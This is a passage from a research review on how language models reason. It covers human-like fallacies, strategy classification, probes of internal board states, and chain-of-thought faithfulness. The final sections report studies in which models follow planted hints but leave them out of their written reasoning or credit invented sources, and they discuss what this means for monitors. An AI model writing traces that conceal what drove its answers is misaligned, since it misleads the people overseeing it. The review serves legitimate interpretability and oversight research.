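The other reason is that language models learn from text that people wrote. If people commit a fallacy often enough in writing, a model can learn to continue the premises with the usual wrong conclusion. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023), in *Humans in Humans Out*, argue that even text full of good reasoning could teach these errors. According to the erotetic theory, people handle "if there is an ace, there is a king" by asking whether they are in a situation with an ace and a king or in one without an ace. When they learn that there is an ace, they choose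 the first situation and correctly conclude that there is a king. When the alternatives are "an ace and a queen" and "a king and a jack", the same habit leads them to conclude that there is a queen. This is wrong because an ace may also be present in the second situation. A system that learned the habit from correct examples would also apply it in cases where it fails.

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica tested this idea on 61 problems from Koralus's book. GPT-3 produced a predicted fallacy on 18% of the problems, GPT-3.5 on 33% and GPT-4 on 34%. Their shares of correct answers were 56%, 48% and 64%. GPT-4 thus made more of these human-like errors than GPT-3 but also answered correctly more often. When asked whether the predicted conclusion followed, GPT-4 accepted a fallacy on only 20% of the problems. It did better at judging a conclusion than at producing one, much as GPT-4o did better at judging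 arguments than at constructing countermodels.

Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because PaLM 2 solved some syllogisms that most people get wrong. Eisape and colleagues suggest that it may have learned more careful reasoning from the computer code in its training data. A faulty derivation could also produce the same errors. A system that misreads "an ace and a queen, or a king and a jack" as "if there is an ace, there is a queen", and then applies modus ponens correctly, will reach the same wrong conclusion as one that leaves out a situation. Order effects don't distinguish these explanations either. The order of the premises doesn't change what follows from them, but a language model reads them from left to right, so their order could affect any method it uses.

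For these reasons, Richardson and colleagues make no claim about mechanism. They mention fallacies in human text and training on human preferences as possible causes of the human-like errors. These errors help predict where a language model will go wrong, and someone checking its work can look for overlooked alternatives without knowing why the model missed them. The model's activations give more direct evidence than its errors about whether it represents situations.

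### Which strategies appear in writing

Researchers can also read the answers and classify the reasoning in them. In 2002, Van der Henst and colleagues recorded people thinking aloud as they worked out which colored marbles were in a box, and identified five strategies. In *Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning* (2024), Mondorf and Plank gave the same 12 problems to five language models from 2023, five times each, and had two annotators label all 300 answers.

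In an incremental diagram, a person records every combination of marbles that fits the premises, which is reasoning with situation models. Three of the other strategies are kinds of derivation. Chain construction links conditionals, as in "if blue then white, if white then not red". The compound strategy combines two premises into a new statement and then combines that with another, and concatenation joins several premises into one long statement. Supposition following is harder to classify. A person supposes that there is a blue marble and traces what else must be in the box, which can be seen as deriving from a supposition or filling in a single situation.

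The language models sometimes used a sixth strategy, which Mondorf and Plank call symbolic. It covers both formal logic and truth tables, so it can't be classed as only proof-based or only model-based either. The table shows each strategy as a percentage of all the strategies that a language model or the human participants used. The last column shows the percentage of answers with sound reasoning throughout, which the study of people did not report.

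| | Diagram | Supposition | Chain | Compound | Concatenation | Symbolic | Sound answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 21 | 25 | 19 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Zephyr 7B | 0 | 55.1 | 17.3 | 8.9 | 1.4 | 17.3 | 25.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 38.4 | 10.7 | 38.4 | 3.4 | 9.1 | 25.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 50.2 | 30.2 | 10.9 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0 | 35.7 | 46.9 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 15.0 |
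| Llama 2 70B | 0 | 42.3 | 46.8 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 6.2 | 31.7 |

The strategy people used most never appeared in the language models' answers. Mondorf and Plank think this is because people had pen and paper, which encourage diagrams, while the models could only write text. That is plausible, and it limits what we can infer from the strategy's absence about how these systems reason. People restricted to text might have written out suppositions too.

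The language models also did badly on the task. Their final answers were right between 40% and 57% of the time on problems with two possible answers, whereas every person solved them. The correlation between right answers and sound reasoning was only 0.45. A common error was to check only one case. To establish "either pink or black, but not both", a language model would show that a pink marble rules out a black one, but not check what follows if there is no pink marble. People make this mistake too. The text looks like a derivation, but the error is the one that reasoning with situation models is supposed to produce, so the form of a written answer doesn't reliably show which errors to expect.

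*Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues, 2025) repeated the classification with newer language models and puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. When the prompt did not prescribe a strategy, supposition following appeared in 88% of the answers from Microsoft's Phi-4 and 64% of those from a small version of DeepSeek's R1. When the prompt prescribed one of four strategies, the language models followed it in 32% to 99% of the answers the researchers checked. Prescribing a strategy made little difference to accuracy. Phi-4 solved 47.2% of the puzzles without a prescribed strategy and between 45.1% and 49.0% with one.

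At least one of the four strategies led Phi-4 to the right answer on 82.9% of the puzzles. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that choosing the right strategy for each puzzle could help a great deal. But four attempts are more likely than one to produce a right answer, whatever the strategy. If each attempt had an independent 47% chance of success, at least one would succeed 92% of the time. Showing that different puzzles suit different strategies would require comparing these results with four attempts using the same strategy.

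### The same problems in words, code and truth tables

Having language models write out both kinds of reasoning for the same problems is a more direct way to find out which serves them better. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason via Mixture-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning*, did this with three small models. Each had to decide whether a conclusion was true, false or uncertain given some premises, reasoning in ordinary language, in Python code or in a truth table. The researchers then trained each model for two or three rounds on its own solutions in all three formats, keeping only solutions with the correct final answer and format. The table shows accuracy on the 203 test problems of FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, before and after training.

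| | Ordinary language | Code | Truth table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 42.4% → 61.1% | 38.4% → 61.1% | 36.5% → 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.5% → 76.9% | 56.7% → 73.9% | 63.6% → 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.9% → 75.9% | 62.1% → 68.5% | 69.0% → 71.9% |

The results were similar on 600 problems from ProofWriter, an artificial set whose problems each take five steps. All three systems scored higher with ordinary language than with truth tables, on both sets, before and after training. After training, the gaps were about two to seven percentage points. The systems had seen far more prose than truth tables, so the result may reflect familiarity more than any advantage of derivation.

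The formats also led to different mistakes. Zheng and colleagues used a language model to classify the errors made when reasoning in ordinary language, and nearly two thirds involved overlooking a case or reading a conditional backwards. Truth tables should help with both. After training, Qwen2.5 7B solved 13 FOLIO problems only with a truth table, 8 only in ordinary language and 6 only in code. Of the 13, five required reasoning from "if A then B" to "if not B then not A", five involved "or", and two involved both.

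Gemma 2 9B scored 78.9% on FOLIO when it answered in all three formats and took a majority vote. When Zheng and colleagues trained it on only two formats and still took the vote across all three, it scored 74.9% without truth tables in the training, 72.9% without code, and 72.4% without ordinary language. Three separate copies, each trained on one format, scored 77.3% together. FOLIO's 203 problems make the 78.9% score only eight problems better than 74.9% and three better than 77.3%, so the ranking is somewhat uncertain.

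A further comparison tested whether the variety of formats mattered or only the amount of training data. Gemma 2 2B, reasoning in ordinary language, scored 57.1% after training on three ordinary-language solutions per problem and 61.1% after training on one solution in each format, again a difference of eight problems. The benefit of voting was clearer on hard problems. On FOLIO problems that take five to eight steps, the vote scored 73.0%, about nine points above the average for a single format, while on easy problems it scored slightly below the single-format average.

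The experiment doesn't cleanly compare derivations with situation models, because all three formats involve inference. Nobody runs the code, so the language model has to work out what it would do. A full truth table would be too long, so the language model uses the premises to rule out rows and writes down only the remaining ones. It answers "true" if the conclusion is true in every remaining row, "false" if it is true in none of them, and "uncertain" otherwise. A reader can't tell from the shortened table whether the language model ruled out the missing rows correctly.

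Zheng and colleagues print a truth-table answer that shows when this matters. The problem is about Bonnie, a member of a school club. Members who often perform in talent shows are engaged with school events. Every member either performs or is inactive. Inactive members chaperone dances, and chaperones are not students. Bonnie is either both engaged and a student, or neither. The question is whether she often performs.

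The language model correctly answered "uncertain", but it got the first premise wrong and argued that because Bonnie is not inactive, she doesn't chaperone, which is a fallacy. It still found two situations that fit the actual premises. In one, Bonnie performs, is engaged and is a student, and is neither inactive nor a chaperone. In the other, she is inactive and a chaperone, and she doesn't perform, isn't engaged and isn't a student. Anyone can check both situations against the premises, and together they prove that the answer is "uncertain", however the model found them. If the model had answered "true", the reader would also have had to trust that no other situation fits the premises, and the only support for that would have been the invalid derivation.

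## What has been found inside language models

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change color. A record of a game lists only the squares the players chose, so finding the color of a disc requires replaying the moves. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to continue these lists, then searched its activations for a situation model of the board. Much of the later research on what language models represent follows their method.

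The transformer was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves and was given no rules or pictures. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorization cannot explain this, because when Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data, the error rate on test games was still 0.02%.

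They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Simple probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares, not much better than on an untrained transformer. Probes with one extra layer, which can pick up more complicated patterns, were wrong on as few as 1.7% of squares for the trained transformer, compared with about 26% for an untrained one.

To test whether the transformer used this board, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe read a different state for one chosen square. They then compared the transformer's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. The second result is more impressive because the transformer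 still predicted the legal moves even though the training data contained no such boards.

The simple probes had failed because they were trained to classify each disc as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead labeled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. With these labels, simple probes were right on up to 99.6% of squares. Adding a single vector to the activations at each layer was then enough to flip a disc, and the predictions matched the altered board as well as before. So when a probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that nobody has tested for.

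Even this small transformer seems to have at least two ways of finding legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board. As the board fills up, any given empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a quicker method that doesn't need the whole board may be enough. Editing the transformer's internal board still changed its moves in these late positions, which suggests that it was using the board as well.

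### A rule applied to a board

The Sudoku transformer that Kniazev and Fijalkow studied also has eight layers, and it solves 97.5% of new puzzles. It learned from the output of a solver that first fills every cell where only one digit is possible. The solver then looks for digits that have only one place left in a row, column or box, and guesses and backtracks when neither rule applies.

Probes often misread the digit in a cell, but probes for which digits were still possible there were perfect in the middle layers. Suppose r, c and b are 1 if the digit 7 already appears in a cell's row, column and box, and 0 if it doesn't. In an empty cell, a 7 is possible exactly when

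r + c + b = 0,

which a simple probe can test by adding three numbers. The same sum cannot show whether the cell contains a 7, because all three numbers can be 1 on account of 7s elsewhere while the cell is still empty. The pattern of successes and failures therefore makes sense if the transformer stores facts about rows, columns and boxes. The probes' weights support this. For a given digit, the weights for two cells in the same row or column resembled each other, those for cells that also shared a box did so more strongly, and those for unrelated cells hardly did.

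The transformer's situation model therefore consists of 243 yes-or-no facts, one for each digit in each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes, rather than the grid that a person would draw. Someone who looked for that grid inside the transformer would have found an imprecise version and might have concluded that the transformer represented the puzzle poorly.

Attention heads, the parts of a layer that fetch information from earlier positions, apply the constraints. Many heads in the middle layers specialize in a few rows, columns or boxes. They lower the scores of digits already there and raise the scores of missing ones. When Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the output of three such heads with its average, the scores of illegal placements rose in the region each head covers and fell slightly elsewhere.

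When only one digit is possible for a cell, that digit already ranks first among the nine candidates by the last layer in 98.8% of cases. Each of the 91 neurons that detect such cells then raises the scores of all nine digits for its cell by about the same amount. So the earlier layers determine which digit belongs in the cell, and the neuron marks the cell as ready to be filled. Kniazev and Fijalkow tested this on 1,000 boards with two such cells by disabling the neuron for the cell that the transformer was about to fill. The probability of that placement fell by 0.59, while the score of the other cell's placement rose slightly.

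The neuron therefore works like a rule of inference applied to a board state: if only one digit is possible in a cell, fill that cell, whatever the digit is. The transformer also writes down each placement before making the next, so a long solution is a written chain of such steps, each worked out from an internal board. The transformer could be expected to learn this rule, because the solver that produced its training data applied it before any other. Kniazev and Fijalkow studied only one architecture and one kind of puzzle.

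### Steps on the page and steps across layers

In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2026) call reasoning horizontal when it goes through the text, and vertical when it goes through the layers before the first token of the answer. In their horizontal task, a transformer gets five implications between letters, such as C→D, A→B, B→C, E→F and D→E, and has to say whether a sixth, such as A→F, follows. It must first write the five implications in order, from A→B to E→F, and then 1 for yes or 0 for no.

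A transformer with two layers and a single attention head in each learned this from 3,072 examples and got nearly every new problem right, out of some 469 billion possible ones. Only about a fifth of the training runs succeeded within the time allowed, and Maltoni and Ferrara examined the successful ones. They describe three operations:

1. To complete a rule that begins "A→", the second layer searches the given rules for one that starts with A and copies the letter on its right, B.
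2. To continue the chain after "A→B", it searches for a rule that starts with B and writes B again.
3. To decide, it checks whether the last letter of the question, F, is on the right of any rule it has written.

In the first two operations, more than 99% of the attention went to the position this account predicts. The mechanism works for any letters, so it is a rule in the logician's sense, and the chain it produces is an ordinary derivation that a reader can check.

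The vertical task, which Brinkmann and colleagues had studied in 2024, requires real internal steps. The prompt lists the parent-child links of a family tree with 16 members in random order, and the transformer must write the path from the root to a given member. Some parents have two children, so even the first step depends on where the path has to end. The transformer works backward. If the path is 4, 8, 2, 5, 9, one layer finds that 5 is the parent of 9, the next finds that 2 is the parent of 5, and so on up to 4. Each layer applies the same rule, "if y is on the path, then so is y's parent", to the previous layer's result. The transformer starts writing the path only after this chain is complete, which makes this one of the clearest known cases of internal derivation. If a path has more steps than the transformer's six layers, the transformer works out several parts at once and joins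 them in the last layers, in a way that nobody has fully explained.

Maltoni and Ferrara inspected attention patterns and decoded vectors, but did not intervene on the model. The lack of intervention matters less in the two-layer transformer than it would in a large language model, because the two-layer transformer has few other places where the computation could happen.

When the training data for the first task contained only the final 1 or 0, even the six-layer transformer memorized up to 150,000 examples and did little better than guessing on new ones. On an earlier version of the data, a small transformer did learn to answer without writing any steps. It was counting letters, which worked because the invalid problems always contained one more distinct letter than the valid ones. Its answers on that data could not have revealed this method.

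In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied four general-purpose language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In a typical problem, the model is told that A is true, B is false, and C is defined as "not A or not B", and it has to give the value of C. It must answer in the next token, so all the reasoning is internal. The problems cover 11 kinds of logical rule, and about half require working out an intermediate value first.

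Chen and colleagues averaged out the activations for one part of the prompt at a time, layer by layer. This did the most damage in early layers for the facts, middle layers for the formula, and late layers for the question. The order was the same when the formula came before the facts. They also copied activations between prompts that differed in one fact, and found that the information collects at the last token of each part. Some attention heads in the middle layers retrieve the value of a variable from the facts.

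This is a structured process of logical reasoning, as Chen and colleagues say, but it looks more like evaluating a formula in a situation model than deriving a conclusion. The prompt in the example supplies a complete situation, one row of a truth table, and the language model looks up the values and evaluates the formula. The experiment doesn't show what happens when several situations fit the premises. It also covers only pairs of problems that a language model got right both before and after one fact was flipped. Qwen3-8B answered both correctly on 75% of pairs, Llama 3.1 8B on 38% and Mistral 7B on 35%. Random guessing would give 25%, so some of what the analysis found in the last two may come from lucky guesses.

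### Good predictions from an incoherent map

A program can predict legal moves without a situation model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until every column is full. If each column has room for 1,000 disks, a program that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board.

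Vafa and colleagues therefore proposed two stricter tests. If two sequences lead to the same state, a predictor should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should allow some continuation after one that it rules out after the other. They applied the tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions between intersections in Manhattan, one using shortest routes and another using random walks. The table shows the transformers' scores. The true street map would score 100%.

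| | Shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Top prediction is a legal turn | 100% | 100% |
| Probe identifies the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Same state, same continuations | 10% | 50% |
| Different states, different continuations | 20% | 100% |
| Valid route to the destination | 99% | 99% |
| Valid route when 10% of turns are random detours | 8% | 100% |

The first two rows are the usual evidence for a situation model, and both transformers do very well on them. But the one trained on shortest routes could hardly handle detours. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from the other transformer's routes, it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over one another. Adding errors at the same rate to routes from the true map produced a far more accurate reconstruction, so occasional errors don't explain the result.

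Two of Li and colleagues' Othello transformers performed differently on the same tests. The one trained on random games did well and kept playing legally when someone else's moves replaced its own. The other, trained on a much smaller set of championship games, failed both tests and began making illegal moves as soon as its own were replaced. Li and colleagues' result therefore holds for the transformer with plentiful, varied training data, but we can't assume it holds for others.

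A later study concerned planets. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated orbits until its predictions of the next position were almost perfect. They then trained it a little further to output the force of gravity on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. A system that already represented masses and distances should learn this easily. Instead, the formulas that best fitted its outputs were nonsense, and each of five samples of solar systems produced a different one. In three of them, distance played no part at all.

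*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to the way the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the transformer had to learn from scratch that neighboring bins are close together. Liu and colleagues probed the trained transformer and found that it had learned this only roughly, so it lacked accurate distances. When they used ordinary numbers and added noise during training, a transformer learned to fit ellipses to orbits, as Kepler did. When they also limited its input to the last few positions, it represented forces, as Newton did. Their orbits were simpler, with one planet and a fixed sun, but the results show that the original failure wasn't inevitable and that two systems can predict the same orbits from different situation models.

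### Larger language models

A transformer trained on a single game learns only from that game, while a large language model can draw on much other knowledge and many possible shortcuts. Maltoni and Ferrara caution that a mechanism in a small transformer may not exist in a large one.

Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, borrowed a test from research on human mental models. They gave GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and another version of GPT-4 the code for drawings of pulley systems, and asked for the mechanical advantage, the factor by which the pulleys reduce the force needed to lift a weight. There were five possible values, and the language models were right 23% to 26% of the time. Their estimates mostly followed the number of pulleys.

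In a second test, the language models compared a working system with a jumble of the same parts, and picked the working one 80.7% of the time. A third test replaced the jumble with a system whose parts were neatly connected but passed no force to the weight. Accuracy for the two language models still available fell to 50.8%, no better than guessing, and Claude 3 Opus fell from 92% to 46%. This suggests that the models detected disorder without working out what the ropes would do. But the wording of the question also changed between the two tests, and the language models are now old. Robertson and Wolff acknowledge that answers alone can't establish what a language model represents.

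Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, examined the internal states of language models with up to 70 billion parameters. Each problem lists the contents of seven boxes, describes some objects being added, removed or moved, and then asks what is in one box. A reader with a running situation model would know the contents of every box by the end. In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the last word before the answer detected whether an object was in the box asked about with nearly 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes for which box each mentioned object was in stayed below 30% accuracy.

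Once the question appears, the language model seems to gather the relevant mentions from the text all at once, rather than working through the changes in order across its layers, as in the family-tree task. This is neither a running situation model nor a chain of inferences. When an object is removed from a box, the model marks the object's name as not to be output. The mark isn't tied to that box, so it can cause mistakes about other boxes. Tang and colleagues confirmed several kinds of failure that this mechanism predicts.

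This study used simple probes, and the early Othello results show that such probes can miss a board that the model does represent. The predicted failures make a similar miss less likely here. A difference between the tasks could also explain the contrast in results. The text about the boxes names every object and every change, so a language model can get quite far by looking things up, whereas a list of Othello moves never mentions which discs have changed color.

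### Information that is present but unused

Researchers have also trained probes to read the coordinates of cities and the dates of historical figures from language models' activations, and some have taken the probes' success as a sign of an internal world model. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, trained the same kind of probe on static vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarize which words tend to appear near a name. These probes matched those trained on Pythia-2.8B for coordinates and on Llama 2 7B for year of death. Static vectors involve no reasoning, so the probes' success shows only that the way people write about a place reveals roughly where it is. This objection is weaker for Othello and Sudoku, where the state depends on the whole sequence of moves.

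A transformer may not use information that it has computed. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on nested brackets such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the last one still open. They could use probes to decode how many brackets were open at each point, but removing this information from the activations had almost no effect on accuracy. Blocking the second layer's attention to the matching bracket reduced accuracy by 97 percentage points, while blocking its attention to a randomly chosen position reduced accuracy by about one point.

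Larger language models show the same gap. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), OLMo-2-1B was given sequences generated by a process with hidden states. A probe could read the correct probabilities of those states from the model's activations, but replacing the activations with those from another sequence did not steer its output. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026), a probe could read the expertise of the intended audience almost perfectly, but changing that feature had no effect. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that activations often contain better predictions than the model's output does. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) finds that open-weight language models can represent new patterns from a prompt and still fail to apply them in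 simple tasks.

Only an intervention can show whether the information affects the answer, and it is most convincing when it produces a specific change that researchers predicted. In the Othello experiment, the model's new predictions were the legal moves for the altered board. In the Sudoku experiment, disabling one neuron affected one cell but not another.

A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because a transformer may reach the answer another way, as in the second half of an Othello game. The information may also matter somewhere other than where the researchers removed it. When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the calculation that directs attention, they found that the model did use the number of open brackets in finding the matching bracket.

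Whenever researchers successfully read a board or a tree from a model's activations, they knew the true state at every step, so they could label the activations to train a probe and predict what an edit should do. A monitor of ordinary text would lack this advantage, because nobody has a complete list of the relevant facts when a language model is giving medical advice or running a company's servers. Tools that turn activations into text are partly an attempt to work without such a list.

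## Whether the written trace shows what produced the answer

Most tests of faithfulness involve changing a language model's question or its written steps and seeing what happens to the answer. These tests don't require a list of the facts inside the model, but each detects only some of the ways a trace can mislead. All current tests are proxies. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out that there is no gold-standard measure, because nobody has a record of the underlying reasoning to compare a trace with.

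### Planting a hint

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) made the hint test well known. In one version, a multiple-choice prompt began with solved examples whose right answer was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed such biases, which lowered accuracy on a set of 13 tasks by as much as 36%. The chains of thought gave other reasons for the biased answers and did not mention the pattern.

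In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic examined cases in which a reasoning model switched to a hinted answer after the hint was added. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. A newer collection, BonaFide, contains 1,016 traces from ten language models, all ending in a wrong answer that a hint had suggested. Wang, He and colleagues report in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) that only 12.5% of these traces acknowledge the hint. The rest omit it or credit the answer to an invented source. BonaFide is a test set for detectors, so this figure doesn't measure how often such omissions happen in ordinary use.

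Some answers that match a hint would have been the same without it. Suppose a language model says that the pump is on in 20 of 100 attempts, and in 50 of 100 when a supervisor's note says so. About 20 of the 50 answers probably needed no help from the note. The share that did is at least

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.6,

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of the hinted answer with and without the note. If the trace describes the note's influence in only 30% of the 50 cases, it does so at most half as often as it should, for a score of 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, derive this score and stress that it applies only to a set of answers. Nobody can tell from such an experiment which of the 50 answers the note produced. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) adds that a higher score on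 tests like this need not mean that a monitor has become better at detecting answers the hint caused.

A low score shows that traces leave out a known influence, but not that the rest of the trace had no effect on the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The paper tests this by replacing each trace that fails the hint test with three dots. If the answer changes, the language model was using the text. A trace can fail the hint test and still affect the answer, because the hint may sway one step of a calculation that otherwise runs through the text.

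Mentioning the hint doesn't prove much either. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on 100 accounts of personal conflicts in which most readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The model disagreed with those readers 37% of the time without a hint, and 95% of the time with a hint that the writer was not in the wrong. At least one step changed the probability of the final answer by more than ten percentage points in 58% of the responses without the hint, but in only 15% of those with it. So in most hinted responses, no step had an effect that large, including any step that mentioned the hint, and the answer was nearly certain before the trace began.

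### Cutting and corrupting the steps

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the trace while keeping the question the same. They collected 100 chains of thought from a 175-billion-parameter language model for each question in eight multiple-choice sets. The chains averaged four sentences. In one test, they cut off the trace after each sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer. In another, a second language model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the first model continued from there.

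One of their questions says that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. In the original trace, the language model multiplied the two and got 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%, so its answer clearly depended on the text.

The table shows results for five of the eight sets. The first two columns show how often the answer changed, from 0 (never) to 1 (always), averaged over the places where the researchers intervened.

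| | Cutting the trace | Adding a mistake | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On school science questions, the trace contributed little, because the language model could answer without it. On algebra questions, the model's answer with the complete trace differed from its answer with no trace more than 60% of the time. On LogiQA, unusually, the answers depended on the trace but were hardly more accurate for it, which shows that a trace can be faithful even when the reasoning it records is bad.

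Lanham and colleagues also found that larger language models relied less on their traces. On seven of the eight sets, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did. On addition problems, models of all sizes relied on the trace more when there were more numbers to add. A model that can do a task without writing out the steps needs the trace less, so reliance measured on one task in 2023 is weak evidence about a stronger system or a harder task.

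Two further tests looked for reasoning that the text doesn't state. Replacing the trace with dots did not improve accuracy, though filler does help some later systems. Rewording the trace made almost no difference, so the wording probably did not encode hidden information. Lanham and colleagues present each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure, and acknowledge that they had no independent way to observe the real reasoning.

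An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one. In the test with added mistakes, the language model wrote the rest of the trace itself, so it could correct the mistake there. The answer would then stay the same because the corrected trace produced it.

### How many steps matter

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, applied this approach to single steps in much longer traces. The researchers, at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, slightly changed the numbers in a step, demanded an answer straight after it, and measured how far the probability of the original final answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those altered too. The second condition is there to catch a step that repeats earlier work and could replace it. A step's score is the average size of the two effects,

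score = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|).

A step that scores 0.005 or less moves the probability by no more than half a percentage point on average. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were this weak, as were about 35% of those by Kimi K2.6 and nearly 30% of those by Nemotron 3 Super. Most of the weak steps were intermediate calculations, but some were passages in which the model appeared to check its own work. Accuracy stayed mostly the same when Zhao and colleagues deleted the weakest half of the steps from Nemotron's traces, but fell quickly when they deleted the strongest steps.

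They also trained a smaller Nemotron on traces shortened in this way. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while its average trace fell from 732 tokens to 488, a cut of one third, although the paper reports a reduction of 66%.

The finding that 30% to 60% of steps have minimal effect is evidence against reading a trace as a list of causes, but it probably overstates how much of the text is unnecessary. A language model forced to answer after the second line of a long calculation may have little chance of getting the original answer whether or not that line is right, so an early step can score near zero and still be needed. Zhao and colleagues did find that later steps score higher on average. The deletion experiment has a similar weakness. Once a trace contains "the pump is not on", the line "the valve is not open" is no longer needed to read off the answer, even though the conclusion about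 the pump came from it. Deleting a line afterwards therefore doesn't show that the language model could have reached the answer without writing it.

### Which steps readers think matter

Du and colleagues measured importance differently, and then asked whether a reader could recognize it. They let a language model continue from just before a step and from just after it, 50 times each, and counted how often it arrived at its original answer. The difference is the step's advantage:

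advantage = P(same answer, continuing after the step) − P(same answer, continuing before it).

Because the language model finishes its reasoning each time, an early step gets credit for what it makes possible later. In the trace for one geometry problem, the thought that the problem setup might contain an error changed nothing. A very similar later thought, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

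Such steps are rare. In the mathematics traces of Qwen3-1.7B, with its special reasoning mode off, only 1.8% of steps changed the probability by more than ten points. Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out these steps from the text, and even the best did far worse than measurement noise would allow. Training judges for the task helped mainly on traces that ended in a wrong answer. In those traces, 55% to 60% of the 0.5% of steps that the trained judges ranked highest were consequential, about as many as the noise allowed. In traces that ended in a right answer, only 8% to 16% were, although about 72% was achievable. The success on wrong answers may come partly from an easy cue, because the models that wrote the traces often made up the wrong answer in the last step.

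The judges were language models, so the experiment doesn't directly show what people would miss. It also measures importance narrowly, by a step's advantage, which is how much the step raises the chance of success. Du and colleagues give the example of evaluating a logical formula. A competent system will work out each part correctly every time, so no step raises its chance of success, even though it needs every step to get the answer. The two lines of modus tollens in the pump example would have no advantage for the same reason. Advantage identifies the steps where the language model could easily have gone another way. A reader needs to know where these are to understand why a system chose one treatment over another, but not to check a proof.

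For the same reason, Du and colleagues go too far when they conclude that reasoning mode leads to more problems being effectively solved before the response begins. In this mode, Qwen3-1.7B was likely to reach the right answer from the first step onward in 61% of responses, compared with 24% without it. But each continuation still included the rest of the written reasoning. The figure therefore shows that this reasoning usually succeeds, but it does not show that the language model could have done without it.

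### Comparing the trace with activations

A more direct test would compare the text with the computation, which Wang, He and colleagues attempt with a detector called VERITAS. It uses the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words a layer's activations make a language model more likely to write later. The researchers took pairs of traces on the same question, one labeled faithful and one unfaithful, and divided each trace into five stages. For each layer and stage, they found the words most strongly associated with the faithful traces. On BonaFide these included "text", "provided" and "assess". A simple classifier then labeled new traces based on where the activations matched these words, how strongly they matched, and how the match changed from stage to stage.

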